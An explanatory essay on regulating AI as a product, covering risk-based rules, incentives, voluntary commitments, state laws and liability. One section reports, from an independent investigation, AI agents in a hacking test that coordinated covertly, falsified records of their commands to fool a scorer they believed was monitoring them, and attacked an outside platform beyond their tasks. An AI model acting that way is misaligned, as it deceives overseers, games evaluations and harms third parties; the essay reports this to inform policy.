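# Formal safety regulation of AI products: the case for mandatory safeguards and human oversight

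## What does it mean to regulate AI as a product?

Product safety regulation sets legal duties for makers of products that can injure people, such as toys, lifts, cars, aircraft and drugs. Its methods vary, but many products must meet legal requirements before they go on sale, and a public authority can order them off the market. The European Union extended this approach to artificial intelligence (AI) with its AI Act, proposed in 2021 and enacted in 2024. The United States has no federal equivalent and relies more on companies' voluntary promises, state laws and lawsuits.

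People disagree about whether AI belongs under product safety law, partly because they disagree about what the product is. An AI model is the trained program, in practice a very large file of numbers. An AI system is the product somebody builds around a model, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool. The developer makes the AI, and the deployer uses it in their own work.

An AI triage tool ranks the patients in an emergency department by urgency. A nurse enters each patient's complaint, pulse and blood pressure, and the tool returns a place in the queue. A software company develops the tool, perhaps on top of a general-purpose model licensed from a larger firm, and the hospital deploys it. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Cheng, 2026) summarised an evaluation in which nurses using such a tool identified patients who needed critical care more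 accurately, and patients moved through the department faster. But if the tool gets the ranking wrong, a dying patient can be left in the waiting room.

### The stages at which law can act

In most industries, the manufacturer has the main responsibility for product safety. *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* (2025) explains that regulations and technical standards usually set the requirements, manufacturers maintain internal processes to meet them, and market surveillance authorities check compliance.

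The maker's work starts with a risk assessment. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, explain how this works in established fields such as medical devices. The maker lists the hazards, rates the severity and likelihood of each, and places them on a grid, usually three by three or five by five. A written policy sets which squares are tolerable. For the triage tool, one hazard is that a patient with early sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, gets a low rank. This hazard has the highest severity, so even a small likelihood calls for action. The maker then reduces the risk in a set order, changing the design if possible, then adding guards, and using warnings and instructions last. Finally, the maker has to show that the product's benefits outweigh the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after these steps.

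Design is the earliest point at which the law can intervene. A design requirement for the triage tool might specify which kinds of patient the training data must cover, or forbid the tool from ranking a patient whose blood pressure is missing. It might also govern the threshold score above which the tool flags a patient as critical. A lower threshold catches more sick patients but raises more false alarms, and each false alarm takes a bed or a doctor away from somebody else. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, projected that AI-assisted triage could mean 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness per 10,000 visits, but 45 to 120 more false alarms. These figures depend on assumptions about thresholds and about how common critical illness is. Without a design rule, the developer or the hospital decides whether the trade-off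 is acceptable.

Anyone who writes a testing rule must first define failure. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of earlier studies, found that AI tools underrated the urgency of 2% to 17.2% of cases. Part of that range may reflect different definitions of error, since the study with the lowest figure counted only errors that met a stricter criterion for harm. Older fields have settled such questions. Pouget and Zuhdi point to a European specification for tests that diagnose HIV or the COVID-19 virus, which sets the number of experiments, who should run the test and the score a product must beat. AI standards were not this exact when the two wrote in 2024.

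The next step is permission to sell, which in its strictest form is premarket approval. The product stays off the market until a public authority has judged the evidence and approved it. Looser versions let the maker declare that its own product complies or send it to an outside body for checking. An authority judging the triage tool would want results from hospitals that played no part in its development, which Ashour and colleagues found to be scarce. It would also have to compare the patients the tool would miss with those nurses already miss without it.

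Once the product is on sale, the law can require post-market monitoring and incident reports. This is harder for a tool that ranks patients than for a toaster, because a toaster's owner notices when it catches fire. When a patient waits three hours and collapses, nobody may connect the collapse with the tool unless the hospital routinely compares the tool's rankings with patients' outcomes. A useful reporting rule would therefore apply to both the hospital, which has the outcome data, and the developer, which can find out whether the same fault has occurred elsewhere.

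If the fault is serious, an authority can order a recall. For the triage tool, that would mean switching it off everywhere or going back to an earlier version, which the developer could do quickly if it controls every copy. The hospitals would also need nurses who can still triage by the older paper scales. The last stage is compensation. A harmed patient could sue the hospital, the developer or both, but would usually have to show that the low rank caused the delay, even though a crowded ward or the nurse's own judgement might also have contributed.

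### Rules before harm and rules after it

Economists call rules that apply before an accident *ex ante* and rules that apply afterwards *ex post*. Design requirements, tests and permission to sell are *ex ante*, while compensation is *ex post*. Incident reports and recalls fall in between, because they usually respond to one injury in order to prevent the next.

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, illustrate the choice between liability and regulation with two examples. Requiring permits for people who fell trees in their own yards would cost more than it is worth, since the threat of a lawsuit makes them careful enough. With air pollution, it is cheaper to write good rules than to have everyone who breathes the smoke sue the polluter. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that affect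 which approach is better: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the danger, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether victims would actually sue, and what each system costs to run.

Governments often combine safety regulation with liability. American drug makers must test a drug before the Food and Drug Administration licenses it, and they remain liable if it later injures people. Kolstad and colleagues gave one reason for combining the two. Let *x* be the amount of care a firm takes, *C(x)* the cost of that care, and *A(x)* the expected cost of accidents, which falls as *x* rises. The best level of care for society minimises *C(x) + A(x)*. A firm that pays only when a court finds it negligent will instead minimise *C(x) + R(x)A(x)*, where *R(x)* is the chance that the court finds its care inadequate. Since *R(x)* is less than one, the firm ignores part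 of the expected harm, which gives it a reason to take too little care. But extra care also lowers *R(x)*, which gives the firm a reason to take more care, sometimes more than is best for society.

How much care a firm takes depends on how predictable the courts are. If nobody knows what standard a judge will apply, a little more care hardly changes the firm's odds of losing, so it takes too little. Kolstad and colleagues gave the example of genetic engineering, then a new technology, and AI is in much the same position now. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) collects the views of scholars who add that AI's complexity makes it hard to trace what caused an injury and expensive to sue over one. A safety standard fixed in advance sets a minimum level of care. Kolstad and colleagues also found that the efficient minimum is lower when lawsuits are available than when they aren't, because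 the threat of liability still gives firms some reason to take care.

### What "risk-based" means

Few AI products need to meet all of these requirements, because risk-based regulation imposes more duties on more dangerous uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department as high-risk, so its developer must meet safety requirements before selling it. They do not classify a system that schedules medical appointments as high-risk, although both systems could use the same model.

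Uses near the boundary between classes are difficult to sort. The Commission's draft leaves software that transcribes an emergency call and picks out keywords outside the high-risk class, but includes software that checks the same call for signs of a life-threatening emergency and helps the call-taker to grade it. Adding one feature could therefore move a product into the high-risk class.

Under the draft, a system's risk class depends on its purpose, and adding a person does not by itself lower it. The developer of a triage tool therefore could not avoid the heavier duties just by promising that a nurse will confirm every rank. Human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems. It means that a person can understand, correct, override or stop the system.

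A law can require a safeguard inside the product or a human overseer, but the two protect people in different ways. Suppose the developer programs the triage tool to send any patient whose blood oxygen is below a fixed limit to the front of the queue, whatever score the model gives. That safeguard works equally well at any hour, but only against a danger that somebody foresaw. A nurse can notice a grey-faced man whose record looks fine, but she may also be exhausted, have thirty other people to see, or have learned to trust the screen. An inspector can test the oxygen limit in an afternoon with made-up patients, but would have to watch the ward to check how well the nurse oversees the tool.

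### Why AI is an awkward product

Most product law developed around objects that someone designed for a known purpose and then shipped. AI fits poorly, partly because a modern model learns its behaviour from data during training rather than having engineers write it line by line. Pouget and Zuhdi compare ordinary software to an engine, which engineers can take apart and check piece by piece, and machine learning to the human body, which people can understand only through intensive testing. For this reason, the 2010 software part of IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems, recommends against using AI where safety depends on it.

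A triage experiment published in 2026 illustrates how AI models can learn faults that are hard to detect. Researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center used real emergency records to pair patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. They asked several AI models which patient to see first. With neutral records, the models chose the right patient well above chance. The researchers then added a single detail to the sicker patient's summary. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports that a history of frequent emergency visits turned the choice away from the sicker patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and a psychiatric history in up to 9.5%. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift, although earlier research had suggested it might. Results also varied considerably between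 models. The percentages may not carry over to a hospital, because ranking two patients on paper is easier than running a waiting room. But an inspector could not have found this fault by reading the code, and would have missed it by testing only for racial bias.

Tests prove less about AI models than about other products. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) contrasts AI tests with car crash tests. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand one at any lower speed, because engineers understand the physics. There is no such theory for AI models, so a good score on a thousand test patients gives no firm guarantee about the next patient, whose record may differ in a way that nobody thought to test.

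Risk assessment also depends on a product having an intended use, and a general-purpose model has either none or thousands. Pouget and Zuhdi note that a system that gives medical advice would have to meet different requirements if somebody used it to run job interviews. The firm that trained the underlying model may not know that a hospital is using it.

An AI product's risks can also change after sale. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) compare drugs with banking. A company can do little to make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They consider the most capable AI closer to banking, because attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards and its safety depends on constant monitoring. Recalls are also limited, because anyone can copy a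 published model at almost no cost and no authority can call back all the copies. The technology site AI-Radar cites this ease of copying to argue for regulating how models are used instead.

Several parties share control as well. The larger firm chose the training data for the general-purpose model, the software company adapted it for triage, and the hospital decides how its nurses use the result. Existing safety standards mostly assume that a single developer has full control. A law that burdens only one of these parties may do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a game in which a general-purpose developer and a company that adapts its model each decide how much to invest in safety. One of its authors explained in Fast Company Middle East that weak rules aimed only at the adapting company can backfire, because a constraint on one firm changes what the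 other chooses to do. The game is theoretical and does not measure the effects of any existing law.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) extends this objection, arguing that product standards, being mostly technical, can never be enough because safety depends on the setting. The same triage tool might be safe in a hospital with spare nurses and dangerous in one without. This is a strong argument against a law that covers only the product, but it has less force if the law also binds the deployer.

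### Model, use or company

Lawmakers have to choose what a rule applies to. A rule about using AI to rank emergency patients would cover every tool that does so, regardless of who built it or which model it uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that rules about use become too broad. They cite a 2025 Texas bill that defined a "decision" so broadly that a firm advertising a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment. They also doubt that a user could detect a dangerous tendency a model acquired in training.

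A rule about the model puts the duty on those who can fix a fault once for everybody, but it is hard to decide which models to cover. A 2024 California bill, which never became law, set its main threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. That same year OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding and would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the rule will also have no fixed object to cover if models come to learn continually while in use.

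Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the company, for example any firm that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a rule could cover company practices that are not properties of a model, such as whether the firm vets its staff or guards its technical secrets. They propose it only for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A small company that sells only a triage tool would fall far below the spending threshold, even if its tool assigned many patients the wrong priority.

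Regulators can combine these options. A rule about use could require the triage company to test its tool on past patients and the hospital to report what goes wrong. A rule about models could require the larger firm to tell the triage company what its model does badly, and a rule about companies could govern how that firm protects the model from theft or sabotage.

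## Why not leave safety to the companies?

Companies have reasons to make AI safe even when no law requires it. An AI product that injures people loses customers and attracts lawsuits, and many people who build AI worry about its dangers. Supporters of binding rules think these reasons are too weak, because the people who decide how much to spend on safety do not bear most of the harm when they spend too little.

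### The argument from incentives

Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $10 million and prevent $50 million of expected harm, of which $5 million would fall on the developer as repairs, refunds and lost business. A developer that considers only its own finances would leave the safeguard out, because it would spend $10 million to save $5 million, even though society as a whole would gain $40 million. In general, if a safeguard costs *c* and prevents harm *h*, and such a developer bears a share *s* of that harm, it adds the safeguard only when *sh > c*, whereas society gains whenever *h > c*. In this example *s* is one tenth, and it would have to exceed one fifth for the developer to gain from the safeguard.

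Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. A patient does not choose the triage tool that ranks them too low, and a company may have no contract with the developer of an AI agent that attacks its network.

Customers could make up some of the difference. Suppose 15 of the 50 in harm falls on them. If they could see which products had the safeguard, they would pay up to 15 more for it, and the developer would add it, since 15 and 5 together exceed 10. But a hospital that buys a triage tool can rarely tell how well the developer tested it, so a developer that spent 10 on the safeguard has to charge the same price as a rival that only advertises its commitment to safety. Better information would solve this part of the problem only where customers bear enough of the harm. If their share were 3 instead of 15, the developer would leave the safeguard out even if customers were fully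 informed.

Competition can keep developers from adding a safeguard even when their managers care about outsiders. Suppose the managers value the safeguard at 12, so that a developer with no rivals would add it and come out 2 ahead. Now suppose there are two such developers, and one that adds the safeguard alone releases its product later and loses business worth 6 to the other. It then ends up 4 worse off than if neither had added the safeguard.

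| | Rival adds the safeguard | Rival leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer adds it** | 2 | −4 |
| **Developer leaves it out** | 6 | 0 |

If two rival developers each do better by leaving out a safeguard, whatever the other does, both will leave it out, even though both would be better off if they both included it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A law requiring both developers to include the safeguard would leave both better off, which is one reason a careful company might ask for regulation.

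The argument holds only if the regulator knows roughly how much harm a safeguard prevents and the penalty for leaving it out is large enough. If this safeguard really prevented only 8 of harm, requiring it would waste 2 for every firm that complied. The developer in the first example saves 5 by leaving the safeguard out, so if the authority catches one violation in four, the fine has to exceed 20.

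### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many steps by itself, such as running commands or sending messages. OpenAI let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did.

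The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because nobody could exploit the weakness. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same repository, and on 8 July some began leaving messages for one another there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

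Within hours the agents worked out how to generate the flags. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that got its flag by the wrong route, so they set out to deceive it. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents learned to falsify which command they had run, and METR found such falsification, all of it small-scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. On 11 July the agents began to attack Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the scorer worked. About 700 took part, although their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

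The victim of the break-in was an outsider with no say in how OpenAI isolated its agents. OpenAI's customers could not have judged the safeguards either, since some of the agents ran on an internal model. There is also some evidence of haste. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model security months before the break-in, while executives pressed for faster testing.

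Still, the incident fits the theory imperfectly. OpenAI bore some of the harm when agents later compromised its own infrastructure, so even a selfish company had reason to isolate them better. Part of the failure looks like an ordinary engineering mistake, which an outside inspection might or might not have caught. Premarket approval would also have come too late, because the harm happened while OpenAI was testing its models. A rule to prevent such an incident would have to cover what developers do with their models before selling them.

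METR's account also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigation left out earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the company's planned remedies. METR reported that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. It also acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected its judgement in drafting and editing. METR stands by its findings, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would have less need to worry about being invited.

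The break-in was not an isolated case. METR notes that OpenAI described the earlier training incidents and the later compromise of its systems in a presentation at Black Hat, a security conference. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic had also reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat, and METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

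Readers cannot use such reports to rank the companies by safety. A developer that publishes many incidents may just be looking harder for them, or being more candid, than one that publishes none. While reporting is voluntary, a candid company can look worse than its rivals, which gives it a reason to publish less.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's experience is more directly relevant to competition. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan that required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

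On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

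This is the position of the developer in the table that adds the safeguard alone and ends up with −4. A company that only wanted to drop an expensive promise would say the same thing, and outsiders have trouble telling the difference. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments by any AI company worthless.

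Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. Laboratory trials might have settled the matter, but more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. There were also some safeguards that no single company could provide. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that protecting a model from theft by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. If that is right, a company's goodwill would not be enough even if it had no competitors.

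The new policy still requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Anthropic also sets itself public goals and grades its progress on them, but does not treat them as hard commitments. It had issued three further versions of the policy by 26 May. A company can revise its own policy that quickly because it needs nobody else's agreement. This helps it correct mistakes, but it is worrying that the company can just as easily change rules because they are inconvenient.

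Smaller lapses have occurred elsewhere. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* cites Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document that describes a model's tests and limits, although Google had promised to publish such information.

### The White House's voluntary arrangements

The US federal government has relied mainly on promises. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the White House had cut the review period from 90 days in an earlier version to 30. The companies had wanted 14, according to Aletihad (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that evaluates frontier models, also has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft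 and xAI (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*).

The government kept the details of the June framework confidential. On 9 September a coalition asked the president to publish them, in a letter posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Juan Londoño, a sceptic of regulation at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also complained in *Cato’s Londoño* that the White House had overlooked the question of what its evaluations were supposed to achieve.

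On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a broader agreement, the White House Accord, formally titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, along with outside audits and review by an independent committee of the board. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Gold and Talcott (2026) had raised the question of enforcement in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, before the White House released the text.

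The Accord received its first deadlines on 3 December, as listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

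The promised controls address the right problem. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying they should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor who starts work before an accident could also find faults that METR had to reconstruct afterwards. But each company hires its own auditor and adopts its own internal standards, and no public authority can fine a company for failing the audit. The Accord might ease the race among the six companies if each could see that the others were keeping their commitments, but it does not cover developers that did not sign.

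Two weeks before the Accord, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, had asked the Senate for something stronger. They wanted the government, not the companies, to set mandatory safety standards for advanced AI, along with compulsory independent audits and a federal law that sets a minimum while leaving states free to go further. In their letter, they wrote that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". They cited the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts, which are good evidence that the companies' safeguards had failed but weaker evidence that a government would have chosen better ones. The letter contains no details of what the standards should require.

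### Laws that make a company follow its own plan

Some states have passed laws that demand more than a voluntary promise but less than a safety standard. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, does much the same and takes effect in January 2027. Both laws also require developers to report serious incidents. New York's deadline is 72 hours, and California's depends on the incident's severity. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. Both laws are much less demanding than SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that Newsom vetoed, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

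Such a law lets the state penalise a developer that publishes a plan and then ignores it. But the developer may still change the plan. SB 53 requires it to publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days, so a company could remove a promise to pause from its plan as long as it did so publicly.

The larger gap is that SB 53 does not say how much risk is too much. It requires a developer's plan to describe how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The developer in the first example could publish a plan that leaves out the $10 million safeguard and comply with it fully. The law gives companies some reason to promise less, because a developer that promised the safeguard and then fell behind schedule could face a penalty.

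The plans also cover only the largest dangers. CSIS found that the American laws and bills define a catastrophe by thresholds such as more than 50 or 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. These laws would not cover the triage tool, both because its maker is not a frontier developer and because its errors would kill patients one at a time.

The original laws also did not require anyone outside the company to check its work. New York's legislators removed compulsory outside evaluation from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. California's legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it, so developers need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened the California bill after the technology industry lobbied against it. In 2026, Illinois made outside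 evaluation compulsory in its SB 315.

Disclosure is still useful because journalists, researchers and large customers can compare developers' published plans, and employees can cite a plan when their company departs from it. Disclosure should work best where customers bear much of the harm and can switch developers. It is less suited to risks such as an engineered epidemic, where most victims would have no connection to the developer or its customers.

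California has since begun to fill the gaps. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September 2026 the state adopted laws that the governor's office describes as the country's first standards for independent audits of AI (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). In November the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

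A draft bill in Congress takes a similar approach. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026 and described it in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Large frontier developers would have to write, publish and follow their own plans or face penalties, and independent organisations would audit whether their safety practices were real and effective. Such an audit could expose a company that isn't following its plan, but whether it could also reject a plan as too weak depends on the standard the auditor may apply. Other bills would go further by letting the government stop a release.

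Some developers now ask for binding rules themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a developer's proposal to write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, which would then displace the states' own laws. In September OpenAI asked Congress for common testing rules, incident reporting and compulsory evaluations before deployment. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, warns that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Such a request would make sense both for a careful company caught in a race and for a large one that could handle the paperwork more easily than its smaller rivals.

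### An industry-funded regulator

Another proposal is to let the industry pay for its own regulator, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation, funded by its members' fees, that US brokers must join if they deal with the public. It writes rules, inspects brokers, and can fine them or expel them from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and must approve most of its rules.

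An AI version would collect fees from frontier developers and use them to hire people who understand the models, at salaries a government agency may be unable to match. It could revise a testing standard without waiting for a legislature. Compulsory membership, which the Accord lacks, would also remove the advantage of leaving out a safeguard, because every developer would face the same requirement.

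How well an industry body worked would depend on who controlled its rules. The developers in the table, who valued the safeguard at 12, would vote to impose it on themselves. But developers who counted only the 5 they would save would all vote against it, even though it prevents 50 of harm. An industry body can stop companies from undercutting one another, but it has no reason of its own to protect outsiders. The government's role in FINRA matters for this reason, and an AI version would need an agency that could reject weak rules and insist on stronger ones. The agency would also have to watch for established companies writing rules that keep new competitors out.

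### The case for leaving it to the companies

Opponents of binding rules can point to real voluntary work. Anthropic's policy led it to build filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it put stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025, before any American frontier law was in force. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, and that these policies later informed the laws in California, New York and the EU. Reputation and self-interest explain some of this. A company that wants to sell AI agents to banks and hospitals has good reason to prevent incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and its own network is often the first one a misbehaving agent can reach.

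This record is consistent with the argument from incentives, which is that companies will adopt safeguards that cost little compared with the harm they themselves would suffer. Anthropic put its 2025 safeguards in place at what it called reasonable cost, but warned that this might not hold at higher levels of capability. Damage to a company's reputation also depends on people finding out what happened. The public learned how the Hugging Face agents coordinated because OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand transcripts, which no customer could have demanded.

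Voluntary arrangements can also produce knowledge quickly. METR published its findings about six weeks after the attack, and OpenAI invited its investigators back twice when they found gaps in the data. A company facing a compulsory inquiry might have sent lawyers and disclosed only the minimum. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent and has urged companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the most serious ones.

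The best reason for patience is that early rules may be wrong. Anthropic drew its capability thresholds with care in 2023 and found within three years that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed them. If a legislature had copied those thresholds into law, companies and regulators would have been stuck arguing over them until it amended the law. A bad rule can also delay products that save lives. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, wrote in a post quoted by CGTN (2026) that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America". Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, accordingly welcomes the Accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions open.

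Some rules are much riskier to adopt early than others. A legal threshold for dangerous biological knowledge requires a science of testing that does not yet exist, but legislators do not need that science to require companies to report a break-in, preserve the records and admit an investigator. They can also write a general duty into law and leave the technical detail to a standard that experts update, although someone must then choose the experts.

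Opponents can fairly add that SB 53 did not prevent OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, although it was already in force. Supporters reply that a law requiring companies to follow their own plans was never likely to prevent such an attack. One incident cannot settle the disagreement, because nobody can observe what the same developers would have done under stricter rules.

Even the sponsors of the state laws think AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act. In September 2026 they asked the frontier developers to agree among themselves on a pace of development slow enough for safety research to catch up, with outside parties to verify compliance (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). They presented this as an addition to government action. Each developer would still gain by secretly breaking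 the agreement, so the outside parties would need reliable access to every developer's training and testing. At present, an outside investigator such as METR gets that access only when a company offers it.

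## Could lawsuits and insurance do the job instead?

Liability law makes people and companies pay for injuries they wrongly cause. It could in principle replace many safety rules, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a financial reason to prevent it. The developer in the earlier example left out a $10 million safeguard because it would bear only $5 million of the $50 million in expected harm. If courts made it pay for the other $45 million, it would add the safeguard, and no regulator would need to know the safeguard existed. A lawsuit also lets the injured side demand a company's internal records, which an invited investigator such as METR has no power to do.

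### Carelessness and defects

To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that the company owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the injury. Under strict product liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

Negligence can apply whether or not what caused the harm counts as a product. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes the verdict as a landmark for thousands of similar cases.

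Pure strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity a company takes on, as Shavell (1980) argued in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Suppose a developer tests AI agents as carefully as anyone could reasonably ask. Each test earns it $1 million but still causes $2 million of expected harm to outsiders. Under negligence, the developer pays nothing because it was careful, so it keeps testing, but under strict liability it would lose $1 million per test on average and stop. Product liability is less strict, since many American courts judge a design by whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is close to asking whether the maker was careless.

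### When a company can't pay

Knowledge, one of the four factors Shavell uses to compare liability with regulation, often favours liability. The maker of a triage tool knows its training data and weak spots, while a regulator has to learn about them from scratch. This advantage is smaller for frontier models, because their developers may not know how dangerous the models are either.

Regulation has an advantage over lawsuits when a firm could cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose an AI product has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected loss to society is $100 million. But a firm worth $1 billion can lose no more than $1 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million. It would not spend $20 million on a safeguard that removed the danger, even though society would gain $80 million overall.

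The firm would have even less reason to adopt a safeguard that made the accident less severe. If the safeguard cut the harm from $10 billion to $2 billion, society would save $80 million in expected losses, but the firm would save nothing because either accident would bankrupt it.

The largest developers could pay $10 billion, so this problem is worst among smaller firms, unless the catastrophe is large enough to bankrupt any firm. Firms have even less incentive to prevent accidents if they might escape liability. If a firm has assets *w*, an accident has probability *p* and causes harm *h*, and victims then sue and win with probability *q*, the firm's expected loss is *q* × *p* × the smaller of *h* and *w*. In the example, if *q* is one half, the expected loss falls from $10 million to $5 million.

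*q* may be much lower for the triage tool, because families may never connect a death with the tool, and the developer can blame the nurse who confirmed the rank.

Shavell's fourth factor, administrative cost, often favours liability. Lawsuits cost money mainly after somebody gets hurt, while inspectors have to check safe products as well as dangerous ones. For AI tools that rarely injure anyone, relying on the courts may be much cheaper.

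### Garcia and the question of what a product is

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google that October. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. The defendants replied that the app was a service and that the First Amendment protected its output as speech.

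On 21 May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims that arose from its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims that arose from ideas expressed in the conversations. Earlier rulings had made a similar distinction. Courts had generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, and so had rejected claims over a video game and Dungeons & Dragons, but a Florida trial court had accepted that Lyft's app was a product in a claim that its design had distracted a driver. The judge in Garcia was also "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the app's output was speech.

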